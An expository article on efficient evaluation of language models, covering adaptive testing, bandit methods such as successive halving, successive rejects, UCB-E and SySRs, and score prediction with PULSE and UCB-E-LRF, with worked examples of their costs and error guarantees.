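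Data from Kjorvezir and colleagues show this effect on a real leaderboard. Their mildest reduction kept about a third of the items, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the full one (1 means an identical order), but its top five typically shared about four models with the true top five. With about 11 items left, the correlation was still 0.67, but only about two of the top five matched. Random subsets did slightly better and got worse in the same way as items were removed. A high correlation over 66 models is therefore weak evidence that a subset can find the best one, because most of the correlation comes from telling good models from poor ones.

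### Tests that adapt to each model

A fixed subset contains items that are too easy for some models and too hard for others. Computerized adaptive testing, which some standardized exams use, instead picks each question based on the answers so far. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to tasks with graded scores, such as summaries and translations.

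The test starts with a rough estimate of the model's ability, then chooses the item that gives the most information about it. In IRT, an item's Fisher information is a² × P × (1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the model's chance of answering correctly. For items with the same a, information is largest when P is 50% and about a fifth as large when P is 95%. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the ability and picks the next item to match. The estimate's standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so well-matched items shrink it fastest.

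Balkır and colleagues run this test on several models at once and compare neighbors in the provisional ranking. Once the test reaches 95% confidence in the order of two neighbors, the program stops testing that pair and uses the remaining items on closer pairs. If the budget runs out before it can separate two models, they count as tied.

They evaluated 21 models on five datasets, using nine combinations of dataset and scoring method. In each round they used 17 models to learn the items' difficulties and ranked the other four, with a budget equal to the cost of 20 items per model, about 2% of a full evaluation. They measured agreement with the full ranking by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. Adaptive testing scored 0.75, a fixed subset of the most informative items 0.71, and random items 0.62. Four models form six pairs, so on average adaptive testing put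 0.75 pairs in the wrong order and the fixed subset 0.87. The difference is small, and each of these two methods was the best on four of the nine combinations.

The adaptive test has a clearer advantage when the new models are unlike the old ones. Balkır and colleagues learned the item difficulties from OpenAI, Llama and Gemini models, then ranked one model each from Mistral, Qwen and Amazon's Nova family. The average τ was 0.76 for adaptive testing, 0.63 for the fixed subset and 0.58 for random items. The fixed subset ranked the models perfectly on five of the nine combinations. But it ranked them in roughly reverse order on both versions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and a tester could not have detected this from its output. The adaptive test scored 0.57 and 0.87 on those two versions. Because there were only three models to rank, each of these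 scores is based on just three pairs of models.

Adaptive testing also shows which parts of a ranking are reliable. When the program ranked one model above another, it was right 99% of the time. It reached that accuracy by calling 51% of pairs ties, twice as many as in the full results. It used 20 items per model and would have needed roughly 30 to 100 to reach its own confidence threshold.

The 2% figure also excludes the cost of learning the difficulties, which took full runs of 17 models at four temperature settings. Balkır and colleagues calculate that the method breaks even after about 70 model evaluations on the same dataset. Someone choosing once among ten models for a new task would spend less by running all ten in full.

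### Equal tests for unequal candidates

A fixed subset gives every model the same number of items, even those with no chance of ranking near the top. Balkır and colleagues instead stopped testing clearly separated models early. This used 32% fewer items than giving every model an adaptive test of the same length, with a small loss of accuracy.

In the earlier example of 100 candidates, where 95 trail the best by 20 points, a 100-item subset reduces the total to 10,000 evaluations, but 9,500 of them go to the 95 trailing models. The five leaders get only 100 items each, although separating them reliably takes about 6,500 each.

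## How much does dropping weak models early save?

A tester can avoid that waste by checking scores as they arrive and running the remaining evaluations only on models that could still be the best. Bandit theorists call this problem best-arm identification because they call each candidate an arm. In one experiment by Zhou and colleagues, such a method found the best of 153 models with 8% of the evaluations in a full run. But the savings shrink quickly when several strong models have almost the same score.

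### Successive halving

Successive halving works like a knockout tournament. With m candidates and a budget of B evaluations, the steps are:

1. Divide the budget equally among log₂ m rounds, rounded up to a whole number.
2. In each round, divide that round's share equally among the surviving candidates, and run each of them on new items.
3. Rank the survivors by their average score so far and drop the lower half.
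4. Stop when one candidate is left.

In a round with s survivors, each one answers B / (s × log₂ m) new items. Suppose a tester has 64 models, a benchmark of 1,000 items and a budget of 6,000 evaluations. Rounding down at each step gives this schedule:

| Round | Models left | New items per model | Evaluations | Items per model so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 15 | 960 | 15 |
| 2 | 32 | 31 | 992 | 46 |
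| 3 | 16 | 62 | 992 | 108 |
| 4 | 8 | 125 | 1,000 | 233 |
| 5 | 4 | 250 | 1,000 | 483 |
| 6 | 2 | 500 | 1,000 | 983 |

The total is 5,944 evaluations, compared with 64,000 for a full run. Each round uses about as many evaluations as running one model on the whole benchmark, so the procedure uses about as many as running log₂ m models in full, instead of all m. The saving therefore grows with the number of candidates, from less than threefold for eight models to about 11-fold for 64 and 100-fold for 1,024.

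Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013) introduced the fixed-budget version, which later work calls sequential halving, in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*. They proved that it needs more evaluations than the theoretical minimum only by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of candidates. That factor hardly changes between 64 candidates and 1,000. Stephens (2022) gave a new analysis of the method in a thesis on pure exploration. Language researchers used it before the current wave of large models. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) cites a 2019 study that used it to choose among eight sentiment analysis models.

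### Losing the best model in round one

The schedule is weakest in its first round, which permanently eliminates 32 of the 64 models based on 15 items. The best model is eliminated if at least 32 of its 63 rivals rank above it.

Suppose the best model has a true score of 80%, the rivals all share one lower score, and the models' mistakes are unrelated. The binomial distribution then gives approximately these risks:

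| True score of the rivals | Chance that the best model falls in round one |
|---|---|
| 60% | 4% |
| 70% | 18% |
| 75% | 32% |

A pool with mixed scores gives similar figures if its median model is at the same level. Successive halving is therefore fairly safe for a pool with many poor models but risky for a pool of similar candidates, such as 64 wordings of one prompt.

Lengthening the first round is the remedy that adds the fewest evaluations. Giving each model 30 items instead of 15 adds 960 evaluations, or 16% of the total, and cuts the risk from 18% to about 10% when rivals are at 70%.

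*Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, 2010) gives a general limit on this kind of risk. After n items each, the chance that a given rival has caught up with the best model is at most exp(−n × gap²). With 15 items and a rival 20 points behind (a gap of 0.2), the formula gives 55%, but the actual chance, counting ties, is about 15%. The formula is pessimistic because it holds for any scores between 0 and 1.

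### Successive rejects

Audibert and colleagues proposed dropping one model at a time. Their algorithm, successive rejects, runs in K − 1 phases for K candidates. In phase k, the tester runs every surviving model until it has answered nₖ items, and then drops the one with the lowest average. The number of items is

nₖ = (B − K) / (L × (K + 1 − k)), rounded up,

where L = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K. The constant L makes the total fit the budget.

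For successive rejects with four models and 400 evaluations, L is about 1.58. Each model answers 63 items before the first one is dropped, the remaining three continue to 84, and the last two continue to 126. This uses 399 evaluations. An equal split would give each model 100 items, so successive rejects shifts some evaluations from the weakest models to the last two.

With the same 5,944 evaluations, the successive rejects formula tests each of the 64 models above on 22 items before dropping the first one. It drops the 32nd model after 42 items and tests the two finalists on 693 each. Successive halving drops the 32nd model after 15 items and tests each finalist on 983. Successive rejects therefore tests models on more items before the early eliminations, but leaves fewer evaluations for the final comparison.

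Successive rejects also takes longer than halving because it has 63 phases instead of six rounds. A tester who sends many calls at once can finish a round of halving quickly, but successive rejects has to wait for the slowest call in every phase. Its schedule is also fixed, so, as Audibert and colleagues point out, a model that has clearly fallen behind still gets its full share of items until the phase ends.

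### UCB-E

In both of these methods, a model that leaves cannot return. UCB-E, also from Audibert and colleagues, keeps every model available and decides after each result which one to run next. The name stands for "upper confidence bound exploration". Zhou and colleagues adapted it to score matrices, where it works as follows:

1. Run each candidate once.
2. Give each candidate an index equal to its average score so far plus √(a / n), where n is the number of items it has answered and a is a constant that the tester sets.
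3. Run the candidate with the highest index on a random item it has not seen, and update its index.
4. When the budget runs out, return the candidate with the highest average.

The added term is a bonus for uncertainty, and it shrinks as results accumulate. Suppose a is 1, model A has 80% right after 100 items, model B has 72% after 25, and model C has 40% after 25:

| Model | Average | Bonus | Index |
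|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

UCB-E runs B next, although A has the better average, because B could still be the stronger model. If B still averages 72% after 50 items, its index falls to 0.86 and UCB-E runs A on the next item. Model C isn't run in either case, and may never be run again.

This rule gives each model roughly as many items as are needed to separate it from the leader. If the leader has 80% after 1,000 items, its index is about 0.83. The index of a model at 60% falls below that after about 19 items, and the index of a model at 78% does so after about 375.

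The constant a is hard to choose. If it is too small and the best model scores poorly on its first items, UCB-E stops testing that model and never corrects the mistake. If it is very large, the bonuses outweigh the scores and all models get the same number of items. Audibert and colleagues showed that the right value depends on the gaps between the models, which the tester does not know in advance. They also tried a version that estimates this value during testing. It made fewer mistakes than successive rejects in all their simulations, but they could not prove a guarantee for it.

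### H1, a measure of difficulty

Bandit theorists usually write H, the measure of difficulty from the first section, as H1:

H1 = Σ 1/gapᵢ²

H1 is roughly the number of evaluations a good method needs. Audibert and colleagues add a term to it for the best model, based on that model's distance from the runner-up.

In the earlier example of 100 candidates, four models trail the best one by 2 points and 95 trail it by 20. Each of the four adds 1/0.02² = 2,500 to H1, and each of the 95 adds 1/0.2² = 25. H1 is therefore 12,375, and the four closest models account for about four fifths of it.

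If the tester splits the budget equally, every model gets as many items as the closest pair needs, so the total number of evaluations required scales with the number of candidates divided by the square of the smallest gap. Here that is 100 / 0.02² = 250,000, about 20 times H1, so early elimination can cut evaluations by a factor of roughly 20 at most. If all 99 rivals trailed by 2 points, H1 would be 247,500 and early elimination would save almost nothing.

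Audibert and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better when the models' results are independent. Even a tester who knew all the true scores, but not which model had which score, would sometimes pick the wrong model, with a probability that depends on the budget divided by a quantity closely related to H1. In seven simulated problems with 4 to 30 arms and very different gaps, error rates were roughly similar when the budget was set near H1. Successive rejects clearly beat equal splitting in all seven.

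### Results on real score matrices

Zhou and colleagues tested UCB-E in replay experiments on six complete score matrices:

| Candidates | Size of the matrix | H1 | H1 as a share of the cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts on GSM8K (school mathematics) | 205 × 784 | 107,445 | 67% |
| Prompts on PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 177 × 1,546 | 66,284 | 24% |
| Models and settings on GSM8K | 122 × 1,000 | 20,562 | 17% |
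| Models and settings on PIQA | 103 × 1,000 | 10,273 | 10% |
| Models on AlpacaEval, without GPT-4 Turbo | 153 × 805 | 4,462 | 3.6% |
| Models on AlpacaEval | 154 × 805 | 966 | 0.8% |

They ran each method 50 times per matrix, with different random choices, at budgets from 5% to 100% of the cells. For comparison, they used three methods that spread evaluations at random without favoring strong models.

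GPT-4 Turbo was the judge on AlpacaEval as well as one of the models being judged, and it won clearly. Zhou and colleagues therefore also ran the test with GPT-4 Turbo removed from the matrix. UCB-E then found the best model in all 50 trials with 8% of the evaluations, about 9,900, while the random methods needed 80% to 90%. One of the random methods ran all the models on the same items, so sharing items without dropping weak models did not help much.

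The adaptive methods needed a larger share of the matrix for a perfect record as H1 rose, from just under 5% on the full AlpacaEval matrix to more than 20% on the GSM8K prompts. Prompts are harder to compare than models because they all run on the same model and get similar scores. A variant of UCB-E that also predicts missing scores did better on the two prompt matrices, by about 10% of the matrix, and slightly worse on AlpacaEval.

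The lowest figure partly reflects how Zhou and colleagues ran the experiment. UCB-E evaluated 32 items at a time so that the calls could run in parallel, and it had to test every model on one batch before it could favor any. On AlpacaEval that first pass takes 154 × 32 = 4,928 evaluations, or 4.0% of the matrix, so it used nearly all of the evaluations. Smaller batches would reduce this number, and they also gave better choices in their tests, but the tester has to wait for more rounds of calls.

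A method could also have a perfect record without always picking the top scorer, because Zhou and colleagues counted a choice as correct if its score was within a small margin of the leader's (0.1 or 1 point) or if a statistical test could not tell the two apart. This explains how a method could succeed on the GSM8K prompts with far fewer evaluations than H1. On 784 questions, a single prompt that trails the leader by three questions adds about 68,000 to H1, but it counts as correct with a margin of 1 point. Even 50 successes in 50 trials are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

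The saving also depends on which models are in the pool. The candidates in the two matrices of models and settings came from 11 downloadable models, including GPT-2, a 2019 model that can barely do arithmetic. Any method that uses early scores can discard such candidates almost at once. A company choosing among the current leading models would not include any this weak, so it should expect a smaller saving.

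### The guarantee and the evidence

Zhou and colleagues carried over a guarantee for UCB-E from Audibert and colleagues. With the best value of a, the probability of finding the best of m models with B evaluations is at least

1 − 2Bm × exp(−(B − m) / (18 × H1)).

AlpacaEval with GPT-4 Turbo is the easiest of the six matrices, with m = 154 and H1 = 966. Filling the whole matrix takes B = 123,970 evaluations. At that budget the exponential is about 0.0008, but 2Bm is about 38 million, so the formula gives a lower bound of about −31,000 on the probability of finding the best model. This guarantees nothing, even though filling every cell identifies the winner for certain. The bound rises above zero only at about 320,000 evaluations, 2.6 times as many as the matrix contains.

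The guarantee also does not cover the way Zhou and colleagues ran UCB-E. They set a to 1 because that worked best on all six matrices. For a fixed a, the theorem bounds the chance of error by 2Bm × exp(−2a/25). With a = 1, the exponential is 0.92, so the bound exceeds 1 at every budget.

The guarantee for successive rejects is tighter but still very cautious. Its chance of error is at most

K(K − 1)/2 × exp(−(B − K) / (L × H2)),

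where H2 is the largest value of i/gap² when the candidates are listed from best to worst and i is the position in the list. In the example of 100 candidates, H2 is 12,500 and a 95% guarantee takes about 674,000 evaluations. That is slightly more than the 650,000 that the equal split took in the first section.

These theorems establish how the error falls as the number of evaluations grows and why telling close rivals apart takes most of the evaluations, but they don't give the number of evaluations a tester needs. The evidence for evaluating only 5% or 10% of a matrix comes from replay experiments, so it applies only to pools of candidates that resemble the ones in those experiments.

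### Larger and stronger fields

Two 2026 papers used UCB-E as a baseline on harder problems. In one, Tolochinsky and colleagues built sets of 1,000 models from public results on two benchmarks, with 12,000 and 9,500 items. Each set had one leader, a runner-up about 1, 2 or 3 points behind, and the 998 next-best models, so there was no long tail of weak models. Adding predicted scores to UCB-E, with a correction for their errors, cut the number of calls needed to identify the best model with 95% probability by up to 46% compared with UCB-E alone.

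Xie, He and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices*, replayed several methods with a budget of 10% of a full run. They used Zhou's matrices and a set of MMLU results with 1,500 candidates (15 models times 100 prompt templates) for each of the 57 subjects. Their own method, GittinsEval, starts from an assumption about how scores are usually distributed. It generally matched or beat UCB-E on Zhou's matrices at small budgets, and its lead was larger on MMLU. The strongest version based this assumption on the average scores in the same matrices, but a real tester would have to base it on related tasks or a separate trial.

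Even a careful schedule works less well when there are many candidates. On a subject with 100 questions, 10% of the matrix is 15,000 evaluations, or ten per candidate. Successive rejects would drop the first candidates after only two questions. With so little data, a sensible guess about typical scores helps a lot.

### Testing the survivors on the same items

In Zhou's version of UCB-E, each model answers its own random selection of items. One model may get easier items than another, which adds noise to the comparison. Giving the models the same items removes much of that noise.

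Let X and Y be the scores of two models on one item. The variance of their difference is

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y).

When two models are tested on the same items, the covariance between their scores is usually positive, which reduces the variance of the difference by twice the covariance. The covariance is zero when they are tested on separate items.

For right-or-wrong scores there is a simpler form. On any item, the difference is 1 if only the first model is right, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if they agree. If the models disagree on a share d of the items, then

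Var(X − Y) = d − gap².

Take the earlier pair of models with true scores of 80% and 81%. On separate items, the variance of the difference is 0.16 + 0.154 = 0.314, and detecting the gap takes about 25,000 items per model. Now suppose that both models answer the same items and get different results on 10% of them. The better model is alone in being right on 5.5% of the items, and the weaker one on 4.5%. The variance is then 0.1 − 0.0001, and the number of items becomes

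n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.0999 / 0.01² ≈ 7,800.

That is less than a third as many. If the two models disagreed on 5% of the items, about 3,900 items would be enough. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 31% of the items and pairing would save nothing.

Pairing matters most at the end of an elimination procedure, when the remaining models are close. Suppose the two finalists in the halving example have true scores of 80% and 78% on this kind of task, and each has answered 983 items. If they answered different items, the weaker model would come out ahead about 14% of the time. With the same items, that drops to about 2% if exactly one model is right on 10% of them.

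Testing models on the same items is easy with halving and successive rejects, because all the surviving models have answered the same number of items whenever the tester compares them. The tester only has to fix the order of the items in advance and use it for every model. UCB-E gives models different numbers of items, so their lists overlap only partly.

The theory needs to change too, because the classic analyses assume that the models' results are independent. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* notes that this is false when the models answer the same items. If the results are paired, the chance that a rival catches up with the best model after n items falls roughly as exp(−n × gap² / 2d), where d is the rate at which the two models disagree. A rival that rarely disagrees with the best model is then much easier to rule out than H1 suggests.

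### Synchronized successive rejects

*Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs* (Lyu, Nejma and colleagues, 2026, presented at ICML) introduces Synchronized Successive Rejects (SySRs), a method that combines successive rejects with paired comparisons. All models answer the same questions, and the tester drops the weakest along the way.

With SySRs, the tester doesn't have to set a constant like a. Lyu and colleagues prove a guarantee for it that gets stronger as the models' answers become more alike. Methods that exploit similarity by predicting missing scores instead need several settings and can go wrong if the predictions are bad.

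In a comparison on 15 standard benchmarks, SySRs had the lowest average error rate of the methods tested. It also needed the smallest budget to reliably find the best model when each method was judged on its own hardest benchmark. This worst-case result matters because a tester with a new task cannot know beforehand whether it will suit a given method.

The lay summary of *Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs* reports a saving of up to a factor of three. The variance formula gives about the same figure for two models that disagree on a tenth of the items. The saving should be smaller for pools of very different models.

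Xie and colleagues later included SySRs among the baselines for GittinsEval. GittinsEval generally did as well or better at small budgets, with a larger lead on the MMLU subjects with 1,500 candidates. Lyu and colleagues report how often a method picks the wrong model, while Xie and colleagues report how much worse the chosen model is. SySRs has the practical advantage of needing no starting assumption about the scores.

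### Sharing the random numbers

Even when models answer the same items, their results can differ by luck. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program called a sampler draws one at random. Two identical models would answer some questions differently because their samplers drew different random numbers.

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, remove this source of noise by giving every model's sampler the same random numbers. A common type of sampler adds a separate random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. If two models assign the same probabilities and use the same random numbers, they pick the same token.

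Suppose the answer to a true-or-false question is "true", and model A says "true" with probability 70% and model B with probability 60%. If their answers are sampled with separate random numbers, they differ 46% of the time (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6). If both models use the same random number, they differ only when it falls between 0.6 and 0.7, which happens 10% of the time. The average difference in their scores is 10 points either way, so sharing the number doesn't bias the comparison. But it reduces the variance of the difference from 0.45 to 0.09, so the comparison needs a fifth as many samples.

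Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that coupling reduces the variance for questions with two possible answers, and for one-token answers when the models are similar enough. In general, the reduction is twice the covariance between the coupled scores, just as with shared items. They tested six versions of Meta's Llama models on MMLU, three of different sizes and three compressed copies of the largest. In some subjects, coupling let them reach the same conclusions with up to 40% fewer samples.

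Coupling can also change which model wins when the ranking depends on pairwise preferences. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two equally common types of question:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer, first type | 40% | 48% | 50% |
| Chance of a right answer, second type | 100% | 90% | 89% |
| Average score | 70% | 69% | 69.5% |
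| Win rate, separate random numbers | 15.5% | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Win rate, shared random numbers | 5.3% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

A model wins a comparison when it is right and its opponent is wrong. With separate random numbers, model 1 has the lowest win rate even though it has the highest average score, and more data would not correct this. Many of the wins come from luck on the first type of question, where all three models are unreliable, and the win rate does not subtract losses. The last row applies the same probabilities to questions with two possible answers and a shared random draw. The win rates are then in the same order as the average scores.

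To use this method, the tester must control the sampler, which is possible with downloaded models but usually not with models behind a paid service. The models must also divide text into the same tokens, or the shared random numbers will not line up. The method works best for comparing training checkpoints, compressed copies or prompt wordings for a single downloadable model. These candidates tend to have very similar scores, so dropping weak ones early saves the least for them.

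## Can predicted scores stand in for missing evaluations?

Early elimination saves the fewest evaluations when the candidates are very similar, but similarity also makes their scores easier to predict. If two prompts nearly always succeed and fail on the same items, a tester can predict many of one prompt's scores from the other's. These predictions cost almost nothing and can save many evaluations, but they can also be consistently too high or too low for a given prompt. A tester who treats them as real results can do worse than one who makes no predictions.

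### Why the empty cells are predictable

Some items are hard for every candidate, and some candidates do better on almost every item. The simplest way to use this is to give each candidate i a number uᵢ for its strength and each item j a number vⱼ for its easiness, and to predict the score in their cell as uᵢ × vⱼ. Suppose three items have graded scores and two results are missing:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
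|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Candidate B | 0.60 | ? | ? |

If the pattern holds exactly, B always gets two thirds of A's score, so the missing scores are 0.48 and 0.30. A matrix with this pattern has rank 1. Zhou and colleagues point out that m + n − 1 scores are enough to recover an exact rank-1 matrix with m rows and n columns. For their 205 prompts and 784 mathematics problems, that would be 988 evaluations instead of 160,720.

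A rank-r model gives each candidate and each item r numbers and adds up r products:

Sᵢⱼ ≈ uᵢ₁vⱼ₁ + uᵢ₂vⱼ₂ + … + uᵢᵣvⱼᵣ

This is low-rank factorization, because it replaces the large matrix with the product of two thin ones. Item response theory, which tinyBenchmarks uses, is closely related. Its term a(θ − b) equals θ × a + 1 × (−ab), a sum of two products. The formula then converts this sum into a probability.

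Real score matrices fit the pattern only roughly. In the six matrices that Zhou and colleagues measured, the second pattern was 9% to 37% as strong as the first, judged by singular values. A low ratio is weak evidence that missing scores can be predicted, because in any table of mostly positive scores the first pattern largely reflects the overall average. If a table the size of the GSM8K prompt matrix were filled by independent coin flips with an 80% chance of success, the second pattern would be only about 5% as strong as the first, even though no flip could be predicted from the others. The better test is whether the predictions help a tester find the best candidate.

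### UCB-E-LRF

Zhou and colleagues added predictions to UCB-E, the bandit algorithm that keeps every candidate available. Their version, UCB-E-LRF, works as follows:

1. Evaluate a random 5% of the cells as a warm-up.
2. Fit a rank-1 factorization to the known scores 64 times, leaving out a different random part of them each time.
3. For each empty cell, use the average of the 64 predictions as the predicted score and their standard deviation as the uncertainty.
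4. Give each candidate an index equal to the average of its row, with predictions in the empty cells, plus five times the row's average uncertainty.
5. Run the candidate with the highest index on the 32 items where its predictions are most uncertain.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the candidate with the highest estimated average.

UCB-E-LRF therefore chooses the items as well as the candidate. The extra computing took 143 seconds in one example, compared with 78 hours of GPU time to run all 205 prompts in full.

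Rank 1 worked better than ranks 2 and 5, probably because a higher rank means fitting more numbers to the same few results. A warm-up of 0.5% of the cells did well at first but fell behind later, and a warm-up of 10% used too much of the budget before the algorithm could start choosing.

On the two sets of prompts, UCB-E-LRF saved about 10% of the matrix compared with UCB-E, or about 16,000 evaluations on the GSM8K prompts. On easy problems such as AlpacaEval, it needed 2 to 3 percentage points more of the matrix than UCB-E. The warm-up probably explains much of this, since UCB-E can solve the full AlpacaEval matrix with just under 5% of the cells, about as many as UCB-E-LRF evaluates before it makes its first choice.

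The measure of uncertainty contributed more to the gain than the predicted scores did. Zhou and colleagues also tried a version that used predictions to estimate each candidate's average but otherwise chose candidates and items as UCB-E does. On the GSM8K prompts, it did much worse than the full method.

### The danger of biased predictions

Random errors in predictions tend to cancel out over many items, but a consistent error does not. Suppose a tester runs a model on 1,000 of a benchmark's 10,000 items, and the predictions for the other 9,000 are 3 points too low on average. The estimated score is then 2.7 points too low, while the plain average of the 1,000 real results would typically be off by only about 1.2 points.

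This may be especially likely to affect the best model, because a factorization describes each model through patterns it shares with others. A rank-1 factorization gives every model the same profile of easy and hard items, scaled up or down. If a new model solves problems that all earlier ones failed, its predicted scores on those problems will be too low.

### How PULSE corrects the bias

Tolochinsky and colleagues designed PULSE (Prediction-Powered Unbiased Low-Rank Sequential Evaluation) to use predictions without inheriting their bias. Each time PULSE runs a model on a new item, it picks the item at random from the k items that the model has not yet answered. It then estimates the model's average over all n items as

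(1/n) × [known scores + λ × predictions for the k remaining items + k × (new score − λ × its prediction)]

The first two terms are sums. The last term is the prediction error on the new item, multiplied by k because that item represents all k remaining ones. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on predictions.

Suppose a benchmark has ten items, and a model has answered five and got four right. Its true scores on the other five are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so its true average is 70%. The predictions for those five add up to 3.6, so filling them in gives (4 + 3.6) / 10 = 76%, which is 6 points too high. The table shows PULSE's estimate for each item it might draw next, with predictions (λ = 1) and without them (λ = 0).

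| Item drawn | Prediction | True score | Estimate with predictions | Estimate without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.9 | 1 | 81% | 90% |
| 7 | 0.9 | 1 | 81% | 90% |
| 8 | 0.9 | 1 | 81% | 90% |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0 | 36% | 40% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 71% | 40% |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.6 | 70% | 70% |

Each item is equally likely to be drawn, so both kinds of estimate are right on average, even though the predictions were too high. This holds however bad the predictions are, as long as they and the weight λ are set before the new score is known.

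Predictions therefore affect only the spread of the estimates. In the table, they cut the variance from 0.060 to 0.030. Tolochinsky and colleagues show that with the best choice of λ, the variance shrinks to at most (1 − ρ²) times the original, where ρ is the correlation between the true and predicted scores on the remaining items. In the example, ρ is about 0.7, so this factor is about 0.51.

| Correlation ρ | Variance that remains |
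|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.7 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 19% |

Halving the variance has about the same effect as doubling the number of items, but a correlation of 0.3 between predicted and actual scores saves almost no evaluations. PULSE estimates a good value for λ, the weight it gives the predictions, from earlier results. If the predictions seem useless, it lowers λ towards zero and behaves much like UCB-E.

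A single estimate can be far off, such as the 36% in the table, so PULSE averages the estimates from every step at which it ran the model. That average still includes the noisy early estimates even after the model has answered every item, when the tester knows its exact score. With ρ = 0.7, the plain average of the model's scores becomes more accurate than PULSE's once the model has answered about four fifths of the items, so a tester could switch to it at that point.

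### What PULSE saved

Tolochinsky and colleagues tested PULSE on the scores of about 4,400 models on six benchmarks with 21,500 questions in total. They treated MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,000 questions, as one test and combined the other five benchmarks into a second. They split the models by release date. PULSE learned 100 numbers for each question from the older half, then kept those fixed and learned the matching numbers for the newer models from their results during the test. This split is realistic because a tester usually has results for old models and wants to choose among new ones.

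They ran each method 500 times on the sets of 1,000 strong models described earlier, with a budget of 540,800 evaluations, less than 6% of the full matrix. PULSE identified the best model more often than UCB-E at every budget. Its largest saving was 46% of the evaluations UCB-E needed to identify the best model in 95% of runs. By the variance formula, that saving corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.7.

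They also tested a version of UCB-E that fills the empty cells with predictions and makes no correction. It did worse than every other method, including UCB-E without predictions, at every budget and every gap between the top two models.

The 46% does not include the cost of the earlier results. The older models' scores on MMLU-Pro alone fill about 26 million cells. These scores are free if someone has published them, but a company with a private benchmark has no such scores.

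Tolochinsky and colleagues also prove a lower bound on PULSE's chance of finding the best model. Like the bound for UCB-E, it is far below zero at the setting they used (a = 1).

### Why UCB-E-LRF gained from uncorrected predictions

UCB-E-LRF makes no correction either, yet it beat UCB-E on the prompt sets. This conflicts less with the PULSE result than it seems to, because the uncorrected method in the PULSE experiments uses predictions only to estimate averages, like the reduced version of UCB-E-LRF that lost much of its advantage. Neither experiment shows a large benefit from only replacing missing scores with predictions.

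The candidates also differed. Zhou's prompts all ran on the same model, so a wrong prediction for an item is probably wrong in the same way for most of the prompts, which leaves their order largely intact. The PULSE experiments compared 1,000 different models, using values for each item learned from older models. They counted only the top model as correct, while Zhou and colleagues also accepted candidates very close to the top.

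Tolochinsky and colleagues did not test UCB-E-LRF, so it is unclear whether it or PULSE would perform better on the same data. Someone comparing prompts for one model without earlier results has more reason to try UCB-E-LRF. PULSE is the safer choice for comparing different models on a public benchmark.

The two don't combine easily because PULSE's correction requires every remaining item to have a known, nonzero chance of being picked, while UCB-E-LRF always picks the most uncertain items. A method could instead give every item some chance, with higher chances for more uncertain items, and divide each item's correction by its chance of being picked.

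Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, combine adaptive question choice with a correction of this kind, but to measure the accuracy of one model. The PULSE experiments reuse their data. However, *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which also uses past results to test one new model, found that picking questions uniformly at random was highly competitive with adaptive choice on some datasets. One problem is that a rule that favors a few questions gives the others a tiny chance of being picked. If one of those is picked, dividing by that chance turns an ordinary prediction error into a huge correction.

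### Judge models as predictors

On open-ended tasks, the missing information is often the human verdict, since the candidate's output already exists. A judge model's grade can then play the role of the predicted score. Statisticians call the general approach prediction-powered inference:

estimated score = average judge grade on all outputs + average of (human − judge) on the outputs that people also graded

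Suppose a judge passes 82% of a model's 1,000 outputs. People grade a random 100 of those outputs and pass 75, while the judge passed 80 of the same 100. The correction is −5 points, so the estimated score is 77%.

Suppose also that the judge and the people disagreed on nine of the 100 outputs. The standard error of the estimate is then about 3.1 points, compared with 4.3 points for the 100 human labels alone. Reaching 3.1 points without the judge would take about 195 human labels.

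Recent model judges can agree with people about 91% of the time on some tasks. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models comply with requests that violate research integrity, compared two judges with the majority view of three people. GPT-5.5 agreed with the majority on 90.8% of outputs and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91.5%. Agreement was lowest on prompts that disguised the bad request.

The two judges agreed with each other 96.3% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on about 84% of the outputs at most, so they must often make the same mistakes. A second judge is therefore a poor substitute for human labels.

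Random human checks protect the result even when the judges make the same errors. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested this by raising the correlation between several judges' errors from about 0.16 to 0.82, and separately by making all of them fail on the same 8% of items. The method's error guarantee held in both cases, and it needed fewer human labels than the methods it was compared with.

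### When a judge makes things worse

A bad judge doesn't bias the corrected estimate, but it can make it noisier than the human labels alone. With the judge at full weight (λ = 1), the noise comes mainly from the differences between human and judge grades. If they disagree on a share d of the outputs, the variance of those differences is d minus the square of the judge's average bias. The variance of the human grades is p(1 − p), where p is the model's true score. If the bias is small, the judge helps only when d is below p(1 − p):

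| Model's true score | Agreement with people that the judge must exceed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 75% |
| 80% | 84% |
| 90% | 91% |
| 95% | about 95% |

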